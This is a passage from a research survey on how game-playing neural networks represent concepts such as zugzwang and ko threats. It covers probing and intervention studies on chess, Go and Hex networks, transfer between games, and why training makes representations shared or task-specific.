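A feature that turns off when the player to move in the trébuchet gets a right to pass or a spare move might still not represent zugzwang. That player is losing, and either change improves the result, so a feature that meant only "this player is losing" would turn off too. To rule this out, the experimenter would need positions that are lost for ordinary reasons, such as being a rook down. A zugzwang feature should be inactive in those positions.

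For Go, the corresponding change would be to lift the ko rule. White could recapture at once, so ko threats would have no purpose, but the stones around the ko would look the same. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) probes two networks for Go terms such as "ko", and one of them receives information about ko as a separate grid in its input. An experimenter could easily simulate the rule change in that network by editing the grid and leaving every stone in place. A feature that changed with the grid might only be copying the input, so the experimenter would also have to vary the number of ko threats available.

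### Zugzwang without chess pieces

Combinatorial game theory defines zugzwang without reference to any particular game. It studies games without chance or hidden information, in which two players, Left and Right, take turns and a player who can't move loses. A position is written as $G=\{G^L\mid G^R\}$, with the positions Left can move to before the bar and those Right can move to after it. Larger values are better for Left. For example, a value of 3 means Left has the equivalent of three free moves.

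Kant and Larsson (2025), in *A number game reconciliation*, call a position a zugzwang if

$$G^L<G<G^R$$

for every move by either player, and every position reached by those moves is itself a zugzwang. Their example is $3/2=\{5/4\mid 7/4\}$. If Left moves, the value falls from 3/2 to 5/4, which is worse for Left. If Right moves, it rises to 7/4, which is worse for Right. They prove that the positions meeting this definition are exactly those that John Conway had defined as numbers in the 1970s.

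Elkies shows how this arithmetic works in chess. In one of his diagrams, the player who runs out of pawn moves has to break a trébuchet and lose. White has one free pawn move on one file and four on another, and Black has two on a third. The total is

$$1-2+4=3$$

so White wins whoever moves first.

The theory also explains an ending from a 1929 game between Schweda and Sika. Former world champion Max Euwe and David Hooper had worked out that whoever moved first would win, but found it difficult to explain why. Elkies treated the locked kings and pawns in the centre as a mutual zugzwang worth 0 and added up the values of the remaining pawns. The sum was not positive, negative or zero, which in combinatorial game theory means that the first player wins.

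The two accounts of zugzwang differ slightly. In one example, two opposing pawns on the same file have two empty squares between them, and neither pawn is on its starting square. Whoever moves first leaves one empty square, and the opponent fills it and makes the last move. Elkies counts this as a mutual zugzwang. Kant and Larsson's definition excludes it, because the position after the first move isn't strictly worse for the player who made it. That position is a win for whoever moves there next, which could be either player when it is combined with other positions.

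Chess as a whole also does not fit the theory. The last player to move doesn't necessarily win, games can be drawn, and powerful pieces affect too much of the board for it to divide into independent parts. The method works mainly in endings with few pieces. But the definition of zugzwang requires only players, turns and a comparison of outcomes. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that zugzwang matters more in Othello than in chess, so it isn't confined to chess in practice either.

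### Seki and in-between moves

Seki, a type of position in Go, closely resembles mutual zugzwang. In a simple case, a Black group and a White group share two empty points, which are the only liberties either group has. If Black plays on one of them, both groups have one liberty left, and White fills it and captures Black's stones. If White plays first, Black captures White's stones in the same way, so neither player wants to start.

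In seki, as in the trébuchet, moving there hurts the player who does it. But a Go player may pass, so neither player has to move there, and both groups stay on the board until the game ends.

If Go forbade passing, players would have to move, as in chess. They would first use up harmless moves elsewhere, like the spare pawn moves in Elkies's diagram, and eventually one of them might have to break the seki. A network trained on both games could therefore have a shared feature for "moving here is harmful" and a separate one for "a move is compulsory". In that case, only the combination of the two would be specific to chess, because the main part of zugzwang, the harm in moving, would also occur in Go.

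A ko threat resembles an in-between move in chess. Suppose White's bishop takes a knight and Black can recapture. Black first gives check with a rook on the other side of the board. White has to deal with the check, and then Black takes the bishop. In both games, the sequence is a capture, a forcing move elsewhere, a reply and a recapture.

Black could legally have taken the bishop at once and gave check first only to gain something extra, such as a worse square for White's king. In a ko, by contrast, a player can't legally recapture until they have moved elsewhere, so a threat can be useful even if it gains nothing else. In-between moves also don't normally lead to a long exchange in which each player's supply of threats decides the result.

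The clearest similarity between the two games is the forced reply. Elkies calls chess moves such as checks and captures "entailing" when the opponent has to respond immediately. He gives a symmetrical ending in which each king faces three pawns and whoever moves first wins. The first player can give check with a pawn, and the opponent can't copy this because their king has to move out of check.

Elkies also notes that the ko rule produces values in thirds in Go, and leaves open whether any chess position has such a value. In the position before move 1, Black needs two moves to settle the ko, a capture and a filling move, while White needs one. The two outcomes are three moves apart, so each move is worth a third of the difference between them, or 10 of the 30 points in the example.

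### A vocabulary for many games

These comparisons depend on picking the right pairs of games by hand. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) makes them more systematic with Ludii, a program that describes board games as combinations of small units called ludemes. Version 1.2.0 of Ludii computes 428 concepts, with names as close as possible to those that players and designers use. The concepts cover equipment, rules, mathematics, typical game length and several other areas.

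Ludii obtains some concepts directly from a game's description. If the description includes dice, for example, the game involves chance. To obtain other concepts, it has to play the game many times. In 10,000 random games of Havannah, which is played on hexagonal cells, 73% ended with a loop of stones and 27% with a connection.

Piette and colleagues list 12 popular games. Checkmate occurs in three of them, chess, shogi and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and capture occurs in six, including Go and backgammon. In Ludii, any game can have a rule against repetition. Other games can therefore share this part of ko, but to have ko threats they would also need captures that can undo each other.

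Zugzwang is harder to compute in this way. A description can show that moving is compulsory, but whether every move worsens the player's position depends on what strong players would do next. Random games are a poor guide to that. Ludii can use better players, but it would also need to compare their results after a move with their results after a pass, much as David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's program does.

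### Specific by pattern, by rule or by training

A concept can be tied to one game in three ways, and each calls for a different test.

The trébuchet is a pattern of kings and pawns on particular squares, so it can occur only in games with those pieces. A feature that detects this pattern should respond to it even when a spare move or a right to pass makes it harmless.

Zugzwang and ko threats are specific to games with certain rules. Zugzwang requires an obligation to move, and ko threats require a ban on immediate repetition. Removing the rule from a game removes the concept, and other games with a suitable rule can have the same concept, as Othello shares zugzwang with chess. A network that learned both chess and Othello might represent zugzwang the same way in each, but it could also learn a separate representation for each game.

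A network trained only on chess may have a chess-specific concept of checkmate merely because it has seen no other game, even though shogi and xiangqi also have checkmate. To test this, researchers can train the network on shogi as well and check whether a probe or intervention made for checkmate in chess also works in shogi. Removing a rule from chess would not show whether the concept can carry over to another game.

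In this last sense, every concept in a network trained on only one game is specific to that game, including number and position. A chess network's method of counting pawns may be general enough to count anything, but the network only ever applies it to chess. Finding a concept in such a network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the concept is domain-specific.

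## What has been found inside game-playing networks, and how far it transfers

The first studies of game-playing networks took their probe labels from existing sources: the code of a chess program, teachers' comments on Go games and the standard patterns of Hex. These studies cover many concepts that are easy to label, but provide little evidence about zugzwang or ko threats.

### The first probing studies, 2021–2022

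AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up human concepts from people's games. McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts with linear probes at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during training. They used positions from 100,000 games between people. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took some concepts from the conventional chess program Stockfish 8, whose code scores features such as material, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

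All the information a network's layers hold about the board is already in its input, and the layers can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw input as well. Many concepts were easier to read from the layers than from the input, so the network had partly computed them.

Many concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing quickly. The researchers then tried to predict the network's estimate of who was winning using only the concepts. Material mattered most early on, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. A second training run followed nearly the same course. The pattern therefore recurred across networks, but this doesn't show that either network uses a concept in more than one task.

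The Go study by Tomlin and colleagues took its labels from comments that volunteer teachers had already written on 9,524 games played on full-size boards. There were 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. A position counted as an example of "ko" if its comment contained the word. The study examined two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play and was much stronger.

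The researchers scored each probe by its ROC AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. "Ko" scored 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo, well above the averages of 0.68 and 0.70 for 30 Go terms. The averages were 0.96 and 0.98 for four patterns that a program can find on the board, such as walls of adjacent stones. Much of the difference probably comes from the comments, since teachers often leave out what is obvious and mention things that never happened in the game.

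In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied nine patterns that Hex players know. In a bridge, for example, a player's two stones have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

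For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and trained probes on the activations of an AlphaZero-style network. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. Their measure, selectivity, is the difference

$$\text{selectivity}=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{real boards})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{rearranged boards})$$

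They also tested whether the program used the patterns. For each pattern, they used 100 positions that the program could win only by finding the right replies. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help to connect stones. The full program, which searches through possible continuations, passed these tests earlier in training than the network alone. Apparently the search discovered the patterns first, and the network then learned them from it.

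Probes for a bridge worked best in the final layers when completing it would win at once, and in the middle layers when it was only useful for later. This difference in depth doesn't show whether the network uses the same coordinates in both cases.

Lovering and colleagues note that they did not check whether misreading a pattern led to a mistake on the same board, and that a program could pass every test for a helpful pattern by detecting that the opponent's chain was nearly complete.

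### "Ko" is not "ko threat"

Of these results, the one for "ko" comes closest to evidence about ko threats, but it concerns a different concept. A comment may mention ko because there is one on the board, because one might arise, or because a player should have avoided one, and none of these requires a ko threat. The networks also receive much of the relevant information directly. The imitation network has a separate input for ko, and ELF OpenGo receives earlier positions, which show whether a capture would repeat the board.

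Some of the other terms come close to the parts of a ko threat.

| Part of a ko threat | Nearest term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated capture | ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| A move elsewhere | tenuki | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| A forced reply | force | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The low score for "force" may be due to its many everyday uses. The study also included "threat", but only as one of 60 control words.

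A strong Go program could provide better labels. For each move played elsewhere during a ko, it would compare the results of ignoring and answering the move, and label it a ko threat if ignoring it is worse for the opponent.

Stockfish's main evaluation terms don't include zugzwang, and zugzwang can't occur in Hex because an extra stone never hurts its owner. None of these results comes from a test specifically for zugzwang or ko threats.

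### Look-ahead in chess

Zugzwang depends on what happens after the next move, so a network that recognises it in general needs some way of looking ahead. The best evidence that networks do look ahead comes from the transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, which has a separate activation for each square. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues showed that this network uses information about moves it has yet to play.

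Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes the method, an interchange intervention on one square at a time. The experimenter changes a chess puzzle slightly so that the best move is different, then copies the activation for one square from the changed position into the original one. The network becomes much less confident in the correct move when that square is the destination of the player's second move, which is the third in the sequence.

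Cruz extended this to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes for the seventh move were not very accurate, but did better than the same probes on a random network. One attention head in layer 12 helped with the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network handles them in a similar way.

However, the components involved depended on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to another square. When all three moves went to the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When all three went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. So even within chess, the concept "my next move but one" doesn't always depend on the same components.

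This kind of look-ahead might not be enough for zugzwang. Probes could decode the opponent's replies from the activations, but when a reply went to a square that no other move in the line used, changing the activation there had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. To recognise that the opponent is in zugzwang, a network has to account for every reply being bad. The puzzles also had one clear best line, whereas recognising zugzwang requires comparing many. Cruz did find signs that the network considers more than one line of play, so it may be able to make this comparison.

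A network may also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, where a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one example, cutting a single connection in the layer-12 head lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

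About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. To find out why, the researchers measured how the moves preferred at each layer would change a concept such as king safety:

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in Stockfish's score for the concept after that move. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

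Steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. But the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the effect goes beyond restoring lost solutions. Part of the gain may come from bolder play, which suits puzzles. Even so, a network's failure to play a move is poor evidence that it lacks the concept behind the move.

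### Features in a strong chess network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for concepts without choosing them in advance. They studied BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained relatives of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the network's MLP and attention layers do, using a few features at a time.

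The researchers named each feature by looking at the squares where it was most active, then tested the name with a rule. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of the rule's cases in which the feature was active.

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
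| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

Simple features match their names well, but tactical features are often active in only a small fraction of the cases their names cover, which Lin and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. Three chess players rated how consistently features responded, giving those based on MLP layers an average of 4.15 out of 5 and single neurons 2.05.

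The published list has no feature for zugzwang, but it is only a selection. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, reported features that seemed to concern piece safety and rook threats, though the examples were hand-picked. Poupart also noted that a feature could respond differently for White and Black, because the input turns the board round on Black's turn.

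Some features in BT4 might be less specific to chess than their names suggest. Two mark squares that the player's bishop can reach. On an open board, these squares lie along diagonals, which also matter in Othello and Connect Four. The name "bishop" may fit only because every example came from a chess game.

### Chess from unfamiliar starting positions

Chess960 has almost the same rules as chess but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it to test a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They report that its play drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960.

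The probes covered six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). The standard chess positions came from an existing test suite. For Chess960, experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the average accuracy over the six concepts.

| Type of probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
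|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear probe | 82.1% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 10 to 20% on Chess960 and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. The drops for individual concepts are actually between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. They also don't establish memorisation, because the directions learned from standard chess transferred well. Both linear probes did better on Chess960 when trained on standard chess than when trained on Chess960 itself.

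This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since 240 positions is a small training set for a probe. A larger Chess960 set might reveal directions that the standard probes miss. So far, the concepts seem harder to read in Chess960 positions, but little evidence suggests that the network encodes them along different directions.

The probes also became less accurate in deeper layers, with logistic regression falling from 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later representations as alien. A simpler explanation is that the last layers prepare a move and no longer keep all the information behind it in a form a linear probe can read. The decline isn't a general rule. In the Hex network, patterns that could win at once were easiest to read in the final layers, and for most Go terms the probes worked best in the middle to late layers. In Leela, steering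 with human concepts had its largest effect at layer 13 of 15.

### Shapes and rings in Go

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to find out which combinations of stones matter to KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They removed stones from a position and watched how the network's estimate of White's chances changed. The effect of a set of stones $S$ beyond the effects of its smaller subsets is

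$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

where $v(x_T)$ is White's estimated advantage when only the stones in $T$ remain out of those under study. For two stones, this is the value with both, minus the values with each alone, plus the value with neither. If those values are 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the pair has an effect of 0.7 of its own.

Among ten stones, 80 to 85% of the possible combinations had almost no effect. In one example, three three-stone patterns also had an effect in a second position, while an eight-stone pattern did not. The researchers treat large patterns as specific to one position and small ones as common shapes. But an eight-stone pattern will occur in fewer positions than a three-stone pattern however the network represents it, and one example is too few to show how general KataGo's shapes are.

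Large groups are a harder test. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games when KataGo played at superhuman settings. Its most effective method was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically did not detect the danger until it was too late. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

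In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training on ring positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired version, mostly with variations on the ring.

The concept of a group in danger is the same for a ring as for any other shape. KataGo's play suggests that it applies this concept much less reliably to rings than to ordinary shapes, even though both occur in the same game. The games alone don't show why. The network may miscount the ring's liberties, or it may represent the danger and then discount it, as Leela does with some of its solutions. A probe for liberties on rings and ordinary groups could help distinguish these explanations.

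### From one game to another

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same learning method and nearly the same settings to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so no concept passed from one game to another. AlphaZero's mastery of all three games therefore shows that the learning method is general, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of general concepts.

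Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, moved trained networks between games. They used Ludii, which describes all its games in a common format, and networks that apply the same weights at every place on the board and can therefore handle any board size. They matched inputs that had the same meaning in both games, such as the positions of the first player's pieces, matched moves in the same way, and left the layers in between unchanged. The transferred network then played against one trained on the new game, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good.

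| Transfer, with no further training | Games won |
|---|---|
| Small board to larger board, same game | Often above 50%, up to 100% |
| Large board to smaller board, same game | Mostly below 50%, often above 0% |
| Minishogi to shogi | 97% |
| Three shogi variants to Hasami Shogi | 20–50% |
| Several line-making games to Connect6 | Above 30% |
| Most other pairs of different games | Close to 0% |

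The successes are less impressive than they look. All the networks trained for 20 hours, but games on smaller boards were quicker, so the networks playing them got more training and may have won partly for that reason. The same probably applies to Minishogi, which has a 5×5 board instead of shogi's 9×9. The networks are also designed to recognise a shape learned in one corner everywhere else, so the designers built in part of what transfers to a larger board.

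After another 20 hours of training on the new game, transfer generally helped between games in which players make lines. It often hurt when a network moved from Diagonal Hex to ordinary Hex, and many of the transferred networks lost most of their games to networks trained from scratch. In both games, players try to connect sides of the board, but only diagonal neighbours count as connected in Diagonal Hex, and only orthogonal ones in Hex. This difference may have made Hex harder to learn. Soemers and colleagues suggest that draws may also be a cause, since they are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

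Win rates don't show which concepts transferred. The Minishogi network may have kept a representation of checkmate, or only the values of the pieces and how they move. A failed transfer is equally hard to interpret, since a useful concept may be present but not improve play because another part of the network no longer fits.

### What a network that knows only chess cannot show

All the chess results above come from networks trained only on chess, so they can't show which concepts are specific to chess. A feature for forks, for example, may be tied to chess pieces or represent any move that makes two threats at once. Comparing its direction with those in a separate Go network wouldn't show which, because the two networks don't share a coordinate system.

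Testing whether zugzwang is specific to chess therefore requires one network that plays at least two games with zugzwang. Connect Four is a good second game. Players drop discs into columns, and each disc falls to the lowest empty cell. Suppose only one column has room, and a disc there would let the opponent complete a line of four in the cell above. The player to move has to drop a disc there, even though passing would be better.

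Suitable networks already exist. In 2024, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a transformer that learned chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex with a single set of weights. Computers have also solved Connect Four and all chess endings with up to seven pieces, so the experimenter can get the labels by looking up the result with either player to move.

The experimenter would first train a probe on chess endings to distinguish zugzwang from positions that are lost for other reasons, and then test it on Connect Four. The next step would be an interchange intervention between two Connect Four positions, using the subspace found for zugzwang in chess. The player to move would be losing in both, but only the position under test would be a zugzwang. If the subspace represents zugzwang, replacing its contents with those from the other position should raise the network's estimate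 of the position under test. The estimate shouldn't change if the subspace represents only that the player is losing. The normalised recovery would measure how far the two games share coordinates.

Two further concepts would serve as controls. The first is having both bishops, which has no equivalent in Connect Four, so a probe for it should be useless there. A probe for which player is winning should transfer, because both games have that concept. If this second probe doesn't transfer, the network probably represents the two games entirely separately, and a failure of the zugzwang probe would be little evidence about zugzwang in particular.

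Even a clear success would apply only to the network trained on both games, because learning the second game may have changed how it represents the first. To test a network trained only on chess, the experimenter could freeze its middle layers and train only new input and output layers for Connect Four. If the network then learned to play well and the zugzwang probe from chess still worked, its representation of zugzwang would have been usable outside chess before the network saw Connect Four.

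## Why training makes some concepts shared and keeps others apart

A network that learns both chess and Connect Four could learn one representation of zugzwang for both games or a separate one for each, and training can favor either. A shared representation uses less of the network's capacity and lets it apply what it learns about zugzwang in one game to the other. Separate representations make it less likely that learning one game will interfere with the other.

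### Help and interference come from the same overlap

A very simple network is enough to show the trade-off. Its output is the dot product $w^\top x$ of its weights $w$ and an activation $x$. If the output for an example from task B is too high by $e$, the standard training rule changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,e\,x_B$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This also changes the output for an example from task A, by

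$$\Delta w^\top x_A=-\eta\,e\,x_B^\top x_A$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05, $e$ is 2, and both tasks represent the number 3 as $(3,0)$. The output in task A falls by $0.05\times2\times9=0.9$, which helps if that output was also too high and hurts if it was already right. If task B represents 3 as $(0,3)$ instead, the output in task A doesn't change. As long as the same weights apply to both activations, more overlap increases both the potential help and the potential interference.

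Sharing a code across tasks also uses fewer directions. If number takes up 20 directions, ten tasks need 200 with separate codes but only 20 with a shared one.

### One geometry in separate subspaces

A network can get part of both benefits by using the same arrangement in different places. Let $g(n)$ be a short list of values that fixes where the number $n$ stands relative to other numbers, and let

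$$x_A=P_A\,g(n),\qquad x_B=P_B\,g(n),\qquad P_A^\top P_B=0$$

The columns of $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the directions that tasks A and B use, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Weights that read only along task A's directions are unaffected by task B's, so the tasks don't interfere. But multiplying $x_A$ by $P_BP_A^\top$ turns it into $x_B$, and the same matrix works for every number. A network that had learned this conversion from some numbers could use it for the rest. Hu and colleagues interpret their measurements of number in language models as a compromise of this kind, with separate directions for each task but a shared conversion between them.

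The shared arrangement transfers nothing by itself, because some part of the network has to do the conversion. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) describe a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into it at every moment) that moves an arrangement from one place to another. In one task, the network has to remember a direction, wait, and respond in that direction when a signal disappears. While it waits, its activity settles on a ring of nearly stable states, one for each direction. The ring lies at right angles to the output weights, so the network can remember the direction without responding too early. When the signal disappears, the ring rotates until the output weights can turn the remembered direction into a response.

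### Varied data and a general code

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested what makes a network develop a general code. They trained transformers from scratch to continue patterns. Each prompt had three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a second example of the same pattern. After "cup tree cup moon sock" the answer is "moon", and after "cup tree tree moon sock" it is "sock". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and the researchers drew new ones for every prompt.

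The third token shows which pattern applies. A network with a general code would represent its role, A or B, in the same way whatever the token is. To test for this, Li and Webb averaged the activation at the third token over 1,000 prompts of each pattern, which gave $\hat e_A$ for ABA and $\hat e_B$ for ABB. Both sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the averages differed only because of the role. On a new ABA prompt, they then swapped the role at every layer:

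$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

Here $z$ is the activation at the third token. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. A high flip rate shows that the role has the same coordinates and causal effect across tokens.

| What varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
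| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The first row is the least surprising, because models trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. With 100 tokens and two rules, the models could solve new prompts, but their flip rate was still only 5%.

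The restricted tokens in the last row appeared in training only as A or only as B, so the network could recognise the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it to the others. This shortcut worked nearly perfectly on ordinary tests. But when the researchers swapped the A and B roles, models with 100 tokens trained only on restricted tokens failed.

Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even though each token had appeared in only one role during training. Presumably, with thousands of tokens, comparing them is easier than memorising the role of each. A network may therefore handle a word correctly in a role that is new for that word if it has learned the rule from enough other words.

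A difference in pattern length weakens the comparison between two and ten rules. The two rules were patterns of three tokens, while the ten were patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCCC. The longer patterns may account for part of the rise from 5% to 95%.

Variety also affects when a general code appears. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply if they kept training long after that point. Model size also mattered. With 50 tokens, the flip rate when the model first became accurate was 0% for the standard 12-layer model and 96% for a much smaller two-layer model. Li and Webb think the smaller model had no room for the shortcut, which fits the idea that limited capacity favours reuse.

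The design of the network made less difference. A multilayer perceptron without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with 10,000 tokens, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Its flip rate also fell as more tokens were restricted to one role. Three transformers, each with a different design feature removed, reached flip rates of 90 to 100%.

A second task tested whether the networks could link people to their attributes. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". A general solution uses binding IDs, as large language models do. Swapping the IDs produced the other person's attribute in 100% of cases when any token could be a person or an attribute, and in 44% when each token could only be one of the two. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and near 100% with larger vocabularies. The multilayer perceptron again reached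 100%.

These results suggest that a network may learn a narrow code for a concept that appears in only one kind of context during training, because a shortcut that works in that context is enough. For example, a language model might learn a narrow code for ko threats if its training data mentioned them only in comments on Go games. Applying the result to large models is an inference, because Li and Webb's networks were small, learned one artificial task each, and developed only some of the mechanisms that researchers have found in pretrained language models. Large models are trained on far more varied data, which should favour general codes, but they also have more capacity to learn shortcuts.

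### Many tasks in one network

Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks at once. One task was to respond in a remembered direction, and another was to respond in the opposite direction. In a network trained on these two, both tasks used the same ring of states. The researchers showed this by gradually changing the signal for one task into the signal for the other. The ring moved smoothly and stayed intact throughout.

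In the networks trained on all 15 tasks, tasks that needed the same computation generally used the same groups of units. Switching off one group harmed performance on the tasks that needed its computation and left most others intact. A few tasks, including two that compare a pair of stimuli, had their own patterns of activity.

Limited capacity doesn't fully explain the sharing. Networks nearly ten times as large and free of noise still reused the same structures. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the networks shared computations because the tasks were made of the same parts.

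The shared parts also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers took trained networks and taught them to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one, adjusting only the weights for the new task's signal. Networks already trained to remember and to reverse in two separate tasks learned the new task about as fast as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Those never trained to reverse learned it much more slowly or not at all.

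Whether tasks share a representation seems to depend more on the computation they require than on their subject. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks that had each learned five tasks, all about choosing between options. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth presented the options one after another, so the network had to remember them, and this task used a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

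A concept can become shared without every training task needing it. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that networks formed general codes for a few underlying variables even when only a fraction of the tasks closely depended on those variables.

However, broad training doesn't guarantee that what a network learns later will be shared. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving them the cities' coordinates. Networks trained on two or three tasks represented the cities in similar ways, even if they had no task in common (CKA was about 0.85 in most of the layers measured). The representations of networks trained on only one task were much less alike.

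Park then took a network that had learned all seven tasks for the original cities and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, mainly through a single task. When that task was about angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when it was about distances, the network could use them only for distances. Tasks that had produced similar representations in separate networks tended to help each other more.

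### Reused attention heads

Language models learn many tasks at once, which gives them many chances to reuse components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which found the 78% overlap in attention heads between two tasks mentioned earlier, also includes an experiment that goes beyond counting shared heads. To complete "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads away from "Robert", so they copy "Matthew" instead.

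In the other task, the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active here too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do in the task with the names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from that task, so they could use the same kind of signal in both, although the model didn't normally produce a useful one in the colour task.

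This is better evidence of a shared procedure than the overlap alone, since Li and Subramani found high overlap even between unrelated tasks. When they disabled the heads and MLP blocks that belonged to only one of two circuits, this usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own. The exception was addition, where disabling the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so reuse was far from complete.

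Two later studies suggest what partial reuse may look like. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined the heads that make a language model repeat material from its prompt. Searches with different relations found different but overlapping sets of heads, and the effect of the shared heads transferred between relations of different kinds. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that even a shared head may respond to different facts in each task and affect later components differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) recommends making no assumption about reuse in a new setting.

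### Breadth or abstractness

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors. If a concept occurs in only one kind of context, a representation that works only there causes no more training errors than a general one. When a concept occurs in many kinds of context, every example can improve a general representation, while separate representations each improve from only some of the examples. Whether a network shares a concept across tasks should therefore depend on how many kinds of context the concept occurs in during training, not on how abstract it is, since training does not measure abstractness.

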